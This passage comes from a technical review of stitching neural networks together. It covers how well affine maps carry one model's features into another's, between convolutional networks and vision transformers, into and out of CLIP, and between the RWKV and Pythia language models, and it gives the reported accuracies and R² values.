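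For each of the 90 ordered pairs, they fitted the label-free ridge regression from the previous section and tested the joined network on 50,000 images not used in training or fitting. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly for some of the pairs.

| Front model | Its own classifier | Inception-v2's classifier | ResNet-v1-152's classifier | NASNet's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
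| Inception-v1 | 71.1 | 62.9 | 68.5 | 65.0 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 74.6 | 66.2 | 71.6 | 69.2 |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 78.7 | 74.4 | 77.8 | 75.4 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 81.4 | 82.5 | 82.8 |
| The classifier with its own features | | 73.9 | 78.8 | 82.7 |

Across all pairs, the median change in accuracy relative to the front model's own was −1.90%, and the worst was −11.6%. A change of −1.90% takes a network from 80% to about 78.5%. The untrained PNASNet did far worse as a front model, so training accounts for nearly all of the match. The least accurate front models had the biggest losses, which McNeely-White and colleagues take as a sign that networks converge on similar solutions as they get better at the task.

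### How a classifier can improve on borrowed features

ResNet-v2-152's classifier scored 82.5% with features mapped from PNASNet's by regression, but only 78.7% with ResNet's own features. This seems odd, because the regression was fitted to reproduce ResNet's features, including their flaws.

McNeely-White and colleagues say that the map lets some additional helpful information through. The regression itself suggests how. ResNet's features can be split into a part that PNASNet's features predict linearly and a remainder:

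f_B(x) = M f_A(x) + b + e(x)

The joined network drops the remainder e(x), which includes many of ResNet's individual mistakes. Suppose ResNet puts most photographs of wolves in one region of its feature space but a few among the huskies, while PNASNet puts all the wolves together. Nothing in PNASNet's features distinguishes the misplaced wolves, so the map sends them to where ResNet puts wolves on average, and ResNet's classifier then classifies them correctly.

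However, every front model did best with its own classifier. The joined PNASNet–ResNet network reached 105% of ResNet's accuracy but only 99% of PNASNet's, so whether it counts as an improvement depends on which of the two it is compared with.

### Adding transformers and CLIP

All ten of those networks are convolutional. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, ran a similar test that crossed families. They used 27 models in six groups:

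| Group | Models |
|---|---|
| Supervised ResNets | ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 |
| Robust ResNets | Three versions of ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes to the image |
| Supervised vision transformers | Two sizes each of Swin, DeiT and ConViT |
| Self-supervised ResNets | Four networks trained without labels, by the methods MoCo, DINO and SimCLR |
| Self-supervised vision transformers | Four networks trained without labels, by MoCo and DINO |
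| CLIP | Four ResNets and four vision transformers |

CLIP models train an image encoder and a text encoder together on captioned pictures, so that a picture and its caption end up with similar vectors. All the other models learned from ImageNet alone.

Moayeri and colleagues fitted an affine map by least squares on the ImageNet training images, without labels, and scored it on the test images. They first rescaled every model's features to the same variance, because some models' features are so small that rounding errors made the fit inaccurate. R² was above 0.6 in many cases, and the joined networks generally kept much of the back model's accuracy. Supervised vision transformers were especially good front models for other networks' classifiers.

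R² was higher within a group than between groups, so architecture or training affects the features. The groups that share both an architecture and a training method fit best, as one would expect if both matter. An R² of 0.6 leaves 40% of the variance unexplained. The Pythia experiment showed that this much unexplained variance could easily ruin a network if many layers came after the stitch. Here only one linear layer follows, and it discards any variation that doesn't affect the class scores.

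### How much data the map needs

Moayeri and colleagues also used less data to fit maps from three models into a self-supervised ResNet-50. A random fifth of the training images, about 260,000, was roughly enough to recover the ResNet-50's accuracy.

They then kept only the images from some of the classes, and about a third of the classes was enough to recover the accuracy. In the clustering explanation from the previous section, a stitch only has to send each class's cluster of points to the right place. A stitch that did only this would have no way of placing the other two thirds of the classes. The actual stitch must be relying on features that many classes share, perhaps fur or wheels, and that the two networks arrange in a similar way. This result is among the hardest of those with final features to explain without some shared geometry, although it comes from only one back model.

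### Why maps out of CLIP do worse

Most models mapped well into CLIP's space, but maps from CLIP into the other models retained less accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this mainly to the relatively low dimension of CLIP's vectors, which gives the regression fewer inputs to predict from.

CLIP ViT-B/16 gives 512 numbers per image and ResNet-50 gives 2,048. An affine map from the first to the second has rank at most 512, so the converted vectors all lie in a 512-dimensional slice of the larger space. R² therefore cannot exceed the share of ResNet-50's variance that lies along its top 512 principal components, the directions in which its features vary most.

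But this limit may be quite loose. Moayeri and colleagues note that image features are highly redundant and that their effective dimension is fairly low. If most of ResNet's variance lies along a few hundred directions, 512 numbers could be enough to capture it. A difference in dimension also doesn't easily explain the results for supervised transformers. Moayeri and colleagues say the transformers in one of their tests, including DeiT, have fewer features than CLIP, yet the supervised transformers do well as front models.

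CLIP's lower retained accuracy may partly reflect the measure itself, which is relative to the back model's accuracy. CLIP was never trained to separate ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so its features may separate similar dog breeds less cleanly. If so, the joined network would score lower even with the best possible map. Training a linear classifier directly on CLIP's features would test this. If that classifier also did worse than the back model, the shortfall would come from CLIP's features and not from a mismatch between the two spaces.

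### Do the main directions correspond?

An affine map can mix all of model A's features to predict each of model B's. Moayeri and colleagues asked whether this much mixing is necessary. They reduced each model's features to the top 40 principal components, ordered by variance, and fitted a map between the two sets.

If the first component in A corresponds to the first in B, the second to the second and so on, the matrix should be nearly diagonal. To measure this, they scaled each row to length one and added up the squared entries in each row within five places of the diagonal. A row of random entries would score about 11/40, or 0.28, in the middle of the matrix and lower near the top and bottom.

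The average matrix was almost diagonal for the four CLIP models that OpenAI trained, two ResNets and two vision transformers. Four of the six pairings join a ResNet to a transformer, so the average mostly reflects cross-family pairs. The supervised ResNets showed the same pattern among themselves, as did the self-supervised ResNets. The supervised vision transformers did not, even though they all use attention and learned from the same labelled images.

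So two architecture families trained in the same way matched each other more closely, component by component, than several supervised transformers did. This is surprising if architecture mainly determines the geometry. The supervised transformers may still be related, because components with similar variances can easily swap places or mix, and an unrestricted affine map can undo that.

### Reading a network's features with words

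The maps into CLIP allow a stricter test, because CLIP also has a text encoder that turns phrases such as "a photo of a turtle" into vectors in the same space. One can use the affine map to convert an image's features from another model, such as a ResNet, and then choose the class whose text vector points in the most similar direction. The map is fitted only on pairs of image vectors, without the text vectors.

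The models in this test had about 25 million parameters and were trained on roughly 0.3% as much data as CLIP. On a task with 17 broad categories, the self-supervised transformers reached 85%, although they were trained without labels. On a few tasks, the converted features outperformed those of CLIP's own image encoder, which was more than three times as large.

On one of those tasks, naming colours, most models did better than CLIP. But the test set had just eleven plain patches, one per colour, so this is very weak evidence. Most models were only slightly better than chance at reading digits. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that training on ImageNet does little to teach a network the difference between a 3 and an 8. CLIP also had difficulty with handwritten digits.

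Moayeri and colleagues tested finer descriptions on RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet pictures in ten classes, labeled for 28 attributes. They scored each picture by how well its converted ResNet-50 features matched the text vector for each attribute. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A linear classifier that used only these 28 scores classified 93.8% of the pictures correctly, compared with 94.5% for one that used the true attribute labels.

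They also compared this map, fitted by direct matching, with one fitted to the task loss for classifying ImageNet pictures by the text vectors of their class names. The table shows the average gain in accuracy from direct matching over the task-loss map for two ResNets and two transformers.

| Test tasks | ResNets | Vision transformers | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related to ImageNet | −1.5% | −8.5% | −5.0% |
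| Not related to ImageNet | +14.7% | +7.7% | +11.2% |

The task-loss map did better than the directly matched map on tasks like the one it was fitted on, but much worse on others, such as recognising textures and hair colour. It could discard anything that didn't help to tell the ImageNet classes apart. The directly matched map had to preserve more, and much of that was useful. This is good evidence that the match between final features goes beyond the 1,000 classes.

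### Newer evidence

Other researchers have since used the same kind of map as a tool. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) converts a classifier's features into CLIP's space to describe in words what led to a decision. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025), an affine map from ResNet-18 to CLIP ViT-B/16 had an R² of 0.786 on RIVAL10 test images. Both models have 512 features, so a difference in dimension doesn't affect the result. But RIVAL10 has only ten classes, as different as trucks and ships, so much of the variance is probably between classes, and a map can predict that part just by getting the class right.

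Chen and Bonner (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*. They studied 19 ImageNet classifiers, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, which mix positions with ordinary fully connected layers. They split each layer's activations into principal components, 149,743 in all, and used ridge regression to predict every component from each of the other networks. They defined a component's universality as the median correlation between its predicted and actual values. Most components scored near zero, and only a small subset was predictable from nearly all the other networks.

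This is compatible with a high R². Components differ enormously in variance, and R² gives the most weight to those with the highest variance, whereas Chen and Bonner count all components equally. They expected the most universal components to have high variance, and this partly explained the link they found between universality and similarity to the human brain. A map can therefore predict most of the variance while missing most of the components. Their regressions also used only 872 images, which makes low-variance components hard to predict even if the networks share them.

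Architecture doesn't seem to be the main reason for the mismatch, since 20 copies of ResNet-18 that differed only in their starting weights showed the same pattern. But the experiment doesn't directly test final features. Chen and Bonner pooled all the layers of the predicting network, so a component near the end of one network could be predicted from the middle of another.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked at the layer just before the output in 162 models. They recorded which of 22,248 object photographs each model represents similarly, and broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions per model. They measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. The highest score was 0.54, about 64% of the typical score for repeated runs of the analysis on a single model. Random noise, raw pixels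 and untrained networks scored near the bottom.

To isolate the effect of architecture, one study compared 64 models trained to classify the same ImageNet classes: 34 convolutional networks, 21 transformers, six MLP-Mixers and three hybrids. Architecture had no statistically significant effect on how universal a model's dimensions were. This is indirect evidence that the families are close. Of the study's full set of 162 models, 99 are convolutional, so if convolutional networks mostly resembled each other, they should have had higher universality scores than the transformers. But the estimate is imprecise, and architecture could explain anywhere from none to 29% of the variation between models.

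The dimensions that recurred most often were mainly about what an object is. Human raters judged 80% of them to have a shared meaning, such as animals or food, sometimes along with a shared appearance. Raters could make no sense of 78% of the dimensions that recurred least. These model-specific dimensions contributed just as much to the overall pattern of similarity as the universal ones, and Mahner and colleagues call the convergence "far from complete". They fitted no linear maps between models, but their result suggests that such maps would carry across the kind of object most reliably.

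Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, found that one vision model's features can predict another's better than the reverse. For each image, they took its nearest neighbour in one model's space and checked how highly that neighbour ranked in the other's. The score runs from 0, when the nearest neighbours always agree, to about 1, when they are unrelated. Late layers of DINOv2, a large self-supervised transformer, predicted the layers of a supervised vision transformer with a score of 0.4 or lower, compared with about 0.6 in the opposite direction. Between DINOv2 and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional classifier, the score was around 0.5 in both directions.

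Mahaut and Baroni found a likely cause in the late layers of the supervised transformer and ConvNeXt classifiers, which had lost much of the information about colour, edges and texture that DINOv2 kept. This resembles the asymmetry with CLIP, except that here the models differ in the information their features hold, not in the number of features. No matrix can restore information that the front model has discarded. Still, nearest neighbours are a poor guide to how well an affine map would do, because stretching a space along one axis can change which points are closest.

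### Vision state-space models

Nobody seems to have published a linear fit to the final features of a vision state-space model. The nearest evidence is in *Norm or Direction?* (2026), which uses centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare VMamba, a vision version of Mamba, with MambaOut, a similar design that uses convolution without the state-space recurrence. CKA is a similarity score that equals 1 when two sets of activations differ only by a rotation and a change of scale.

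The early stages of VMamba and MambaOut had high CKA scores, but VMamba's final stage scored low. That stage also differed from VMamba's earlier blocks, and it changed a lot when VMamba was fine-tuned to outline objects instead of classifying pictures. MambaOut stayed much the same throughout. If this pattern holds for other vision state-space models, their final features may be harder to match than those of convolutional networks and transformers. But a low CKA score doesn't rule out an affine match, because a few directions with very large variance can dominate the score, and an affine map could shrink them.

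### Before the last layer

In all the joined networks above, B's attention or convolution layers never process a converted vector. They affect the results only because they produced the regression targets and shaped the classifier during training. The experiments therefore can't show whether the two networks compute their final features in similar ways.

Mahaut and Baroni give an example of how the routes could differ. Of two networks that sort objects by both shape and colour, one could extract the shape first and the other the colour first. Their final features might match perfectly. But halfway through, one network would have extracted only shape and the other only colour, so an affine map fitted at that point could fail completely.

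## Can the middle layers of a convolutional network be joined to those of a vision transformer?

At least one such join works with both networks frozen, using an affine stitch to feed the output of a ResNet's early layers into most of a transformer. But the test was so easy that it shows little about how much accuracy the join loses. Other researchers retrained the joined network, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the two halves were compatible beforehand.

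### Why the middle is harder than the end

In the middle layers, each network has a vector for every position instead of one for the whole image, and the back model's remaining layers have to process all the converted vectors together.

The positions in the two networks often don't line up. The table shows the grid of positions and the length of each vector for a picture of 224 × 224 pixels. ResNet-18 is convolutional, and the other two are transformers.

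| Network | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 56 × 56, 64 | 28 × 28, 128 | 14 × 14, 256 | 7 × 7, 512 |
| Swin-Ti | 56 × 56, 96 | 28 × 28, 192 | 14 × 14, 384 | 7 × 7, 768 |
| DeiT-S | 14 × 14, 384 | 14 × 14, 384 | 14 × 14, 384 | 14 × 14, 384 |

DeiT-S is a plain vision transformer that uses the same patch grid in every layer. Feeding it from ResNet-18's first stage requires merging each block of 16 grid cells into one, which discards fine detail. Feeding it from the fourth stage means using each ResNet vector for four patches. Only the third stage's grid matches, though ResNet-18 still has no counterpart to DeiT's class token.

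The two networks also differ in how much of the picture each vector can depend on. After the first stage of ResNet-18, a vector can depend on a square of 43 × 43 pixels, and after the second stage, 99 × 99. In DeiT, every patch can draw on the whole picture from the first attention layer. Suppose DeiT's vector for a dog's ear depends partly on the tail at the far side of the picture. The ResNet's early vector for the ear contains nothing about the tail, so a stitch that converts each position separately can't reproduce that dependence. This limits R² under direct matching. The joined network may still work, because the attention layers after the stitch can add information about the tail.

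The two kinds of network can also differ in the range of their activations. Many convolutional networks set negative activations to zero (an operation called ReLU), but an affine map can output negative values. Lenc and Vedaldi found their maps for flipped and rotated images harder to fit after the ReLU than before it. Normalisation differs too. Bansal and colleagues put a normalisation step on each side of the stitch for convolutional networks, but used a plain 768 × 768 matrix for vision transformers.

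Swin is a transformer that avoids many of these problems because its layout resembles a convolutional network's. Its grid shrinks in step with a ResNet's, it has no class token, and it computes attention within windows of 7 × 7 positions, which shift from one block to the next. All the specific pairs of a convolutional network and a transformer described below use Swin, so they are easy cases, and the results may not hold for plain vision transformers such as DeiT.

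### Frozen stitches between convolutional networks

Joining layers from two networks can increase error even when both are convolutional. In Lenc and Vedaldi's first experiments, the early layers were the easiest to exchange. Replacing AlexNet's first convolutional layer with one from a network trained on photographs of places left its ImageNet error at 43%, but replacing the first four raised it to 54%.

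They later stitched together AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, whose designs vary more. VGG-16 is deeper than AlexNet, with 13 convolutional layers, and unlike ResNet-50 it has no residual connections. They kept both halves frozen and fitted the stitch on the task loss, resizing the grid where necessary. Without stitching, AlexNet misclassifies 42.5% of ImageNet pictures and VGG-16 misclassifies 28.5%.

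The results depended heavily on the direction:

- **AlexNet into VGG-16** worked in part, but almost always with a clear loss compared with VGG-16 alone.
- **VGG-16 into AlexNet** worked well from VGG-16's last convolutional stage, and reduced the error to 34.9%. The joined network therefore retained 113% of AlexNet's accuracy and 91% of VGG-16's.
- **ResNet-50 into VGG-16** failed at most cuts. It worked when the last layers of ResNet-50 fed the last layers of VGG-16.
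- **VGG-16 into ResNet-50** failed everywhere, with an error above 90%.

The success of VGG-16 in front of AlexNet is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems. The same VGG-16 output could replace AlexNet's activations anywhere from the second convolutional layer to the last pooling layer, and it is unlikely to resemble all of them. The stitch probably passes on information about the image's class that VGG-16 has already extracted.

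The total failure in front of ResNet-50 is also hard to interpret. Lenc and Vedaldi suspected that features from a network without residual connections are incompatible with a network that has them. But in *ReStNet*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) joined the early layers of VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, to a frozen ResNet-34. The joined network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 83.2% and 92.3%, depending on where the networks were cut, compared with 92.3% for VGG-11 and 95.1% for ResNet-34. Residual connections therefore don't rule out such a join, at least with ten classes. In the earlier experiment, the stitch started from random values and was trained on about 1.4 million images, little more than one pass through ImageNet, so longer training might have produced a working map.

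Grid size predicted compatibility better than depth did, but imperfectly. When Lenc and Vedaldi stitched layers within a single network, errors ranged from 59.2% to 95.4% among pairs that needed the same grid reduction, a factor of about two in each direction.

### A frozen ResNet in front of a frozen Swin

Wang and colleagues wanted to build networks of different sizes for small devices without training each one from scratch. To join a ResNet-18 to a Swin-Ti, they used a convolution as the stitch and flattened its output into a sequence of tokens. They trained about 30,000 of the joined network's 26.74 million weights.

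They computed the CKA similarity of every pair of layers and cut at the most similar pair that kept the network within a size limit. Judging by the weight counts, the first block of ResNet-18's second stage probably feeds a 1 × 1 stitch that replaces the output of Swin's second stage, since this arrangement has exactly 26.74 million weights. ResNet-18 would then contribute its first seven convolutional layers, while Swin would keep eight of its twelve blocks and about 96% of its weights. Both grids are 28 × 28 at that point, so no resizing is needed.

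The test used Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes that are easy to tell apart, such as church and parachute. The joined network classified 99.72% of the pictures correctly, compared with 99.49% for Swin-Ti alone and 97.78% for ResNet-18 alone. On Imagenette's 3,925 test pictures, these scores correspond to 11, 20 and 87 mistakes.

Wang and colleagues describe the joined network as remarkably better than Swin, but it classified only nine more pictures correctly. Most of Imagenette's test pictures must also come from the ImageNet training set, on which both original networks were trained, because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 pictures per class. With so few errors to compare, the test can't distinguish a nearly perfect stitch from one that loses a lot of detail.

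The result is more interesting with an early cut than with one near the output. After seven convolutional layers, a ResNet has probably not sorted photographs into ten tight clusters, so the stitch can't work just by moving each class's cluster to where Swin needs it. Swin's remaining blocks have to do most of the recognition, and they can do it with convolutional features. But Wang and colleagues report no control with an untrained ResNet, and eight trained Swin blocks might separate ten very different classes even from random features.

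A harder task would also help. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Wang and colleagues' best join of ResNet-34 to VGG-11 classified 71.5% of images correctly, compared with 76.7% for ResNet-34 and 67.3% for VGG-11. The join was 5.2 percentage points less accurate than ResNet-34, even though both networks were convolutional. A ResNet–Swin join on the same data would show whether accuracy drops further when the networks come from different families.

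*Deep Model Reassembly* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) may be a second case with frozen blocks. It cut many trained networks into blocks, grouped the blocks by the similarity of their inputs and outputs, and searched for good combinations within a size limit. Blocks of different widths were joined with 1 × 1 convolutions. The best assembly reached 78.6% on ImageNet, a much more demanding test than Imagenette, with all the blocks frozen, and 83.2% after the whole network was trained. But the method can mix convolutional networks and transformers without having to, so the frozen score is evidence that the two families can be joined only if the best assembly contained both.

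### Joins that retrain both halves

When the weights on both sides of a join can change, a good score after training is weak evidence that the original activations matched, because training may have made the parts compatible. In a comparison involving only transformers, Pan and colleagues joined nine blocks of DeiT-S to three blocks of the larger DeiT-B. The joined network reached 80.0% on ImageNet when they started from the trained networks and trained many such joins together for 50 epochs (passes through the data). The same combination reached 79.4% when trained from random weights for 300 epochs.

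A combination of six blocks from each network failed to train from random weights but reached 81.5% when built from trained parts. This could reflect shared geometry, or trained layers may just be a better starting point than random ones.

To join a convolutional network to a transformer, Pan and colleagues put ResNet-18 in front of Swin-Ti. They first set the 1 × 1 stitches by least squares on 100 images, then trained all the weights on ImageNet for 30 epochs. The original networks' weights changed more slowly than the stitches during this training. They report that the joined networks "perform favourably", but show the accuracies only as points on a graph.

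The least-squares starting point is most relevant to shared geometry because it directly matches frozen networks to each other. Pan and colleagues tested it without further training only on DeiT models, where some joins did quite well and others poorly. When they trained the stitches alone, again only some joins gave promising results. Stitching frozen networks was therefore unreliable even between transformers of the same series.

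Yang and colleagues give exact figures for a similar pair. They joined the first two stages of ResNet-50 to the last two of Swin-T (also called Swin-Ti), both trained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned the combined network on CIFAR-100.

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.67% |
| Swin-T | 85.56% |
| ResNet-50 joined to Swin-T | 85.77% |
| ResNet-50 trained on species photographs, joined to ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 85.30% |

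The ResNet–Swin join beat Swin-T by 0.21 points, or 21 of the 10,000 test pictures, which is too few to show a real improvement. The join did no visible harm, so fine-tuning was able to repair any mismatch, but the scores don't measure how large that mismatch was.

The most recent system, *KLAS* (Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), is better evidence about where joins work than about whether the families match. Sanyal and colleagues joined ResNets to Swin transformers and fine-tuned the result for 50 epochs with Pan and colleagues' settings. They got a better trade-off between accuracy and computation by choosing the cuts differently. They trained a linear classifier on each block's activations and looked for pairs of blocks whose classifiers gave similar class probabilities. Their score also favours cuts where the next block of the back model changes those probabilities a lot, because such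 a block may be better at compensating for a mismatch.

Among joins between Swin models, this score had a correlation of 0.84 with the accuracy lost after fine-tuning, compared with 0.28 for CKA. When Sanyal and colleagues trained the linear classifiers on shuffled labels, the correlation for their score fell to 0.19. Similar progress in separating the classes was therefore a much better predictor of a successful join than similarity in the overall arrangement of the two blocks' activations. This fits the clustering explanation of task-loss stitching. It also casts some doubt on Wang and colleagues' use of CKA to choose the cut, although more similar layers usually gave better joins in their own tests within families.

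### Vision state-space models

None of these systems includes a vision state-space model such as Vision Mamba or VMamba. The nearest comparison is indirect. In *RNN as Linear Transformer*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured how similar the class token is to each patch of an image, and checked how well these similarities separate the main object from the background. Standard attention did best, followed by Mamba and then linear attention. Mamba's similarity maps were broadly like those of standard attention, but with more background noise. Two models can highlight the same patches but encode their contents very differently, so a stitch between them could still fail.

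### How far the frozen evidence reaches

If the retrained systems are excluded, the only evidence for a specific pair of families comes from ResNet-18 and Swin-Ti on ten classes. It supports the modest claim that a matrix can convert a ResNet's early features into something Swin's later blocks can use for broad distinctions. Early layers were also the easiest to exchange between AlexNet-like networks, probably because they detect edges and textures useful for almost any visual task.

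The evidence doesn't cover joins deeper in the network, where the two families might have extracted different things from the image. It also doesn't cover a transformer placed in front of a convolutional network, and the results with VGG-16 and ResNet-50 show that a join can work in one direction and fail in the other. A more decisive experiment would fit frozen stitches on ImageNet by direct matching, at every stage and in both directions, and compare the losses with those from joining two separately trained ResNets and from joining two separately trained Swin models.

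## Can layers of a recurrent language model be joined to layers of a transformer?

An affine stitch can carry a transformer's activations into a frozen recurrent language model and keep most of that model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. A stitch from the recurrent model into the transformer loses much more. Both results come from NinaXander, a series of joined models that Kotama and colleagues built from RWKV and Pythia. They used direct matching, joined the models in both directions and cut them at several depths, so their experiment tests far more than the single frozen join between ResNet-18 and Swin. But it covers only one pair of models, and that pair is unusually easy to join.

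### A well-matched pair

The recurrent model is RWKV-4-Raven-7B and the transformer is Tulu-Pythia-6.9b. Both have 32 blocks, keep a vector of 4,096 numbers per token, and use the tokenizer of GPT-NeoX-20B, an older language model.

The two models' training data also overlaps. Both base models were trained on the Pile, an 825 GiB collection of English text from 22 kinds of source, including academic papers, web pages, books and code. Their developers then trained them to follow instructions, using different but related mixtures of data. Both mixtures include datasets named Code-Alpaca and ShareGPT. RWKV's also includes the instruction dataset Alpaca, and Pythia's includes GPT-4's answers to the Alpaca instructions. Any match between the activations could therefore come from this shared text, and testing one pair of models can't show how much of it does.

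Neither model is better at everything. Pythia answers more science questions correctly, while RWKV is better at predicting ordinary text.

### Affine maps and an adapter

Kotama and colleagues used two kinds of converter. One is the affine map described in the earlier sections, fitted by ridge regression separately for each layer and direction. They first standardised each activation dimension to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then restored the back model's means and scales after the conversion.

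The other converter is a nonlinear network, the adapter, which handles all 32 layers and both directions. Each model has an encoder E that leads into a shared space of 4,096 dimensions and a decoder D that leads back out. To convert RWKV's standardised vector x_R into Pythia's coordinates, the adapter computes

z_R = norm(E_R(x_R))

x̂_P = D_P(z_R)

where norm shifts and rescales each vector to mean 0 and variance 1. Converting from Pythia to RWKV uses E_P and D_R instead. Training minimises

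‖D_R(z_R + ξ_R) − x_R‖² + ‖D_P(z_P + ξ_P) − x_P‖² + ‖z_R − z_P‖²

The terms with D require each model's vector to be recoverable from its own code z. The term ‖z_R − z_P‖² pulls together the two codes for the same token. On its own, this term would be smallest if every token had the same code. The noise ξ prevents that, because it would hide the differences between codes that hardly vary. No term compares a converted RWKV vector with Pythia's actual one, so the conversion works only if training has made the two codes interchangeable.

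Each encoder and decoder consists of a linear layer, a block that adds a nonlinear correction, and another linear layer. The adapter has 268.5 million weights, 1.9% as many as the two language models combined. Kotama and colleagues trained it on the vectors from all 32 layers at about 232,000 token positions in Alpaca.

### How much of the variance the maps predict

Kotama and colleagues compared the converters at five layers. For each layer, they fitted the affine maps on 50,400 vectors and scored both converters on another 50,400. The table gives the average R².

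| Converter | RWKV to Pythia | Pythia to RWKV |
|---|---|---|
| Affine map | 0.487 | 0.535 |
| Adapter | 0.558 | 0.576 |

The affine map reaches 87% of the adapter's R² from RWKV to Pythia and 93% from Pythia to RWKV. These percentages don't measure how linear the relation between the models is, because the adapter falls well short of the best possible map. It recovers only about 70% of the variance even from a model to itself, where an affine map would lose nothing. A better nonlinear converter might therefore beat the affine maps by more.

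However, the affine maps had less training data than the adapter. With 4,097 inputs and 50,400 training vectors, ordinary least squares has roughly 9% more error on new vectors than it would with unlimited data. Removing that excess would raise the two affine scores to about 0.53 and 0.57, although the ridge penalty probably makes the true correction smaller. The adapter's small lead from Pythia to RWKV could come mostly from its larger training set.

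Both converters leave over 40% of the variance unexplained, so only a test of the joined network can show whether they are good enough.

### Accuracy on science questions

Kotama and colleagues tested the joined models on 2,376 school science questions from ARC-Easy and 1,000 science questions from SciQ. Most have four options, so guessing gets about 25% right. The model's answer is the option with the highest average log-probability per token. The researchers number the blocks from 0, so a cut at layer 4 runs five blocks of the front model and then 27 blocks of the back model. Each entry in the table gives the percentage correct on ARC-Easy and then on SciQ.

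| Network | No cut | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV alone | 61.8 / 67.0 | | | | |
| Pythia alone | 65.3 / 81.0 | | | | |
| Pythia into RWKV, affine | | 60.2 / 69.6 | 56.0 / 68.0 | 57.5 / 69.6 | 59.2 / 68.2 |
| Pythia into RWKV, adapter | | 62.2 / 69.2 | 57.3 / 64.6 | 57.5 / 68.0 | 59.6 / 69.9 |
| RWKV into Pythia, affine | | 41.9 / 47.5 | 43.1 / 49.1 | 34.8 / 35.9 | 39.4 / 42.7 |
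| RWKV into Pythia, adapter | | 59.6 / 70.9 | 59.0 / 67.7 | 48.6 / 54.5 | 47.0 / 51.1 |

When stitching from Pythia into RWKV, the affine stitch and the adapter both average 63.5% over the eight scores. At layer 4, the affine stitch reaches 97% of RWKV's accuracy on ARC-Easy and 104% on SciQ. It reaches 92% and 86% of the accuracy of Pythia, the stronger model on these questions.

The affine stitch from RWKV into Pythia scores 8 to 23 points lower than the adapter. At layer 4 it retains only 64% of Pythia's accuracy on ARC-Easy and 59% on SciQ. Every score is above chance, but only by about ten points at layer 16.

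The near-equality with RWKV is somewhat fragile. When Kotama and colleagues chose options by total log-probability, which favours short options, instead of average log-probability, the adapter's Pythia–RWKV join at layer 4 scored 4.6 points below RWKV on ARC-Easy and 5.7 points below on SciQ. They also trained the adapter with only one random seed. Using a single seed matters less for the affine maps, because ridge regression has an exact solution.

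Some of the questions may have been in the models' training data. A search of part of Pythia's instruction data found 19 of the ARC-Easy questions and four of the SciQ questions word for word, but leaving these out changed no score by more than 0.22 points.

These results differ sharply from Grant's failed swaps between small transformers and recurrent networks. Grant replaced the vector at one position, whereas Kotama and colleagues convert the vectors at every position, so no single vector has to contain everything the front model has computed.

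### Why one direction is worse

The difference in R² between the directions seems too small to explain the difference in accuracy. R² also predicts accuracy poorly here. From RWKV into Pythia, the adapter's R² stays between 0.555 and 0.575 across the four cuts, while accuracy on ARC-Easy falls from 59.6% to 47.0%.

RWKV is weaker on science questions, which may hurt it as a front model at the later cuts but can't explain the result at layer 4. RWKV contributes only five blocks there, and the adapter reaches 59.6% on ARC-Easy using the same RWKV vectors, compared with 41.9% for the affine map. The vectors therefore contain enough information, but the affine map doesn't convert it into a form that Pythia can use.

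The relation may be more curved from RWKV to Pythia than in the other direction. This would fit the adapter's lead in R², which is 0.071 from RWKV to Pythia and 0.041 from Pythia to RWKV. Kotama and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, because the two converters also differ in their training objective, data and regularisation. Their caution is reasonable, but those differences exist in both directions, and performance suffers in only one.

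Pythia may also be less tolerant of errors. When Pythia's own activations pass through the adapter and back into Pythia at layer 4, its accuracy drops by 3.1 points on ARC-Easy and 6.2 on SciQ. RWKV's accuracy does not drop in the same test, although the adapter reconstructs the two models' activations about equally well on average. One possible but untested reason is that attention compares converted vectors with each other, so errors in both vectors affect the result, whereas RWKV makes no such comparison.

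RWKV also loses accuracy at later cuts, dropping from 61.8% to 52.2% on ARC-Easy when its own activations pass through the adapter at layer 24. But the join from Pythia at the same layer scores 59.6%, probably because 25 blocks of Pythia have already computed much of what is needed to answer the question.

### Why removing the nonlinear part proves little

When Kotama and colleagues also switched off the nonlinear correction inside the trained adapter, accuracy fell by at least 11 points in all 16 comparisons. For the layer 4 join from Pythia into RWKV, accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 62.2% to 31.8%. These drops might suggest that only a nonlinear map can connect the two families.

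But a separately fitted affine map scores 60.2% at the same cut, so nonlinearity can't be necessary there. The adapter fails without its nonlinear part because all its parts were trained together. Suppose the correct output is 2x, and training produces a linear path that gives 5x and a nonlinear branch that gives roughly −3x. Their sum is accurate. Removing the branch leaves 5x, which misses the target by 3x and gives an R² of 1 − 9/4 = −1.25, even though the linear map 2x would fit perfectly.

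Two other results suggest that something like this happened. From RWKV to Pythia, R² was 0.56 with the branch at full strength, −0.75 at a quarter strength and −0.41 with no branch. If the branch only added a small nonlinear correction, R² should have fallen gently towards the affine map's value as the branch got weaker. An affine map fitted to imitate the whole adapter also explains 87% of the variance in the adapter's output in this direction and 88% in the other. Most of the adapter's behaviour is therefore close to affine, and the "nonlinear" branch must contribute a large share of that affine behaviour.

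A fair test would train a purely linear adapter on the same data with the same objective. Kotama and colleagues did not do this.

### What the converted vectors carry

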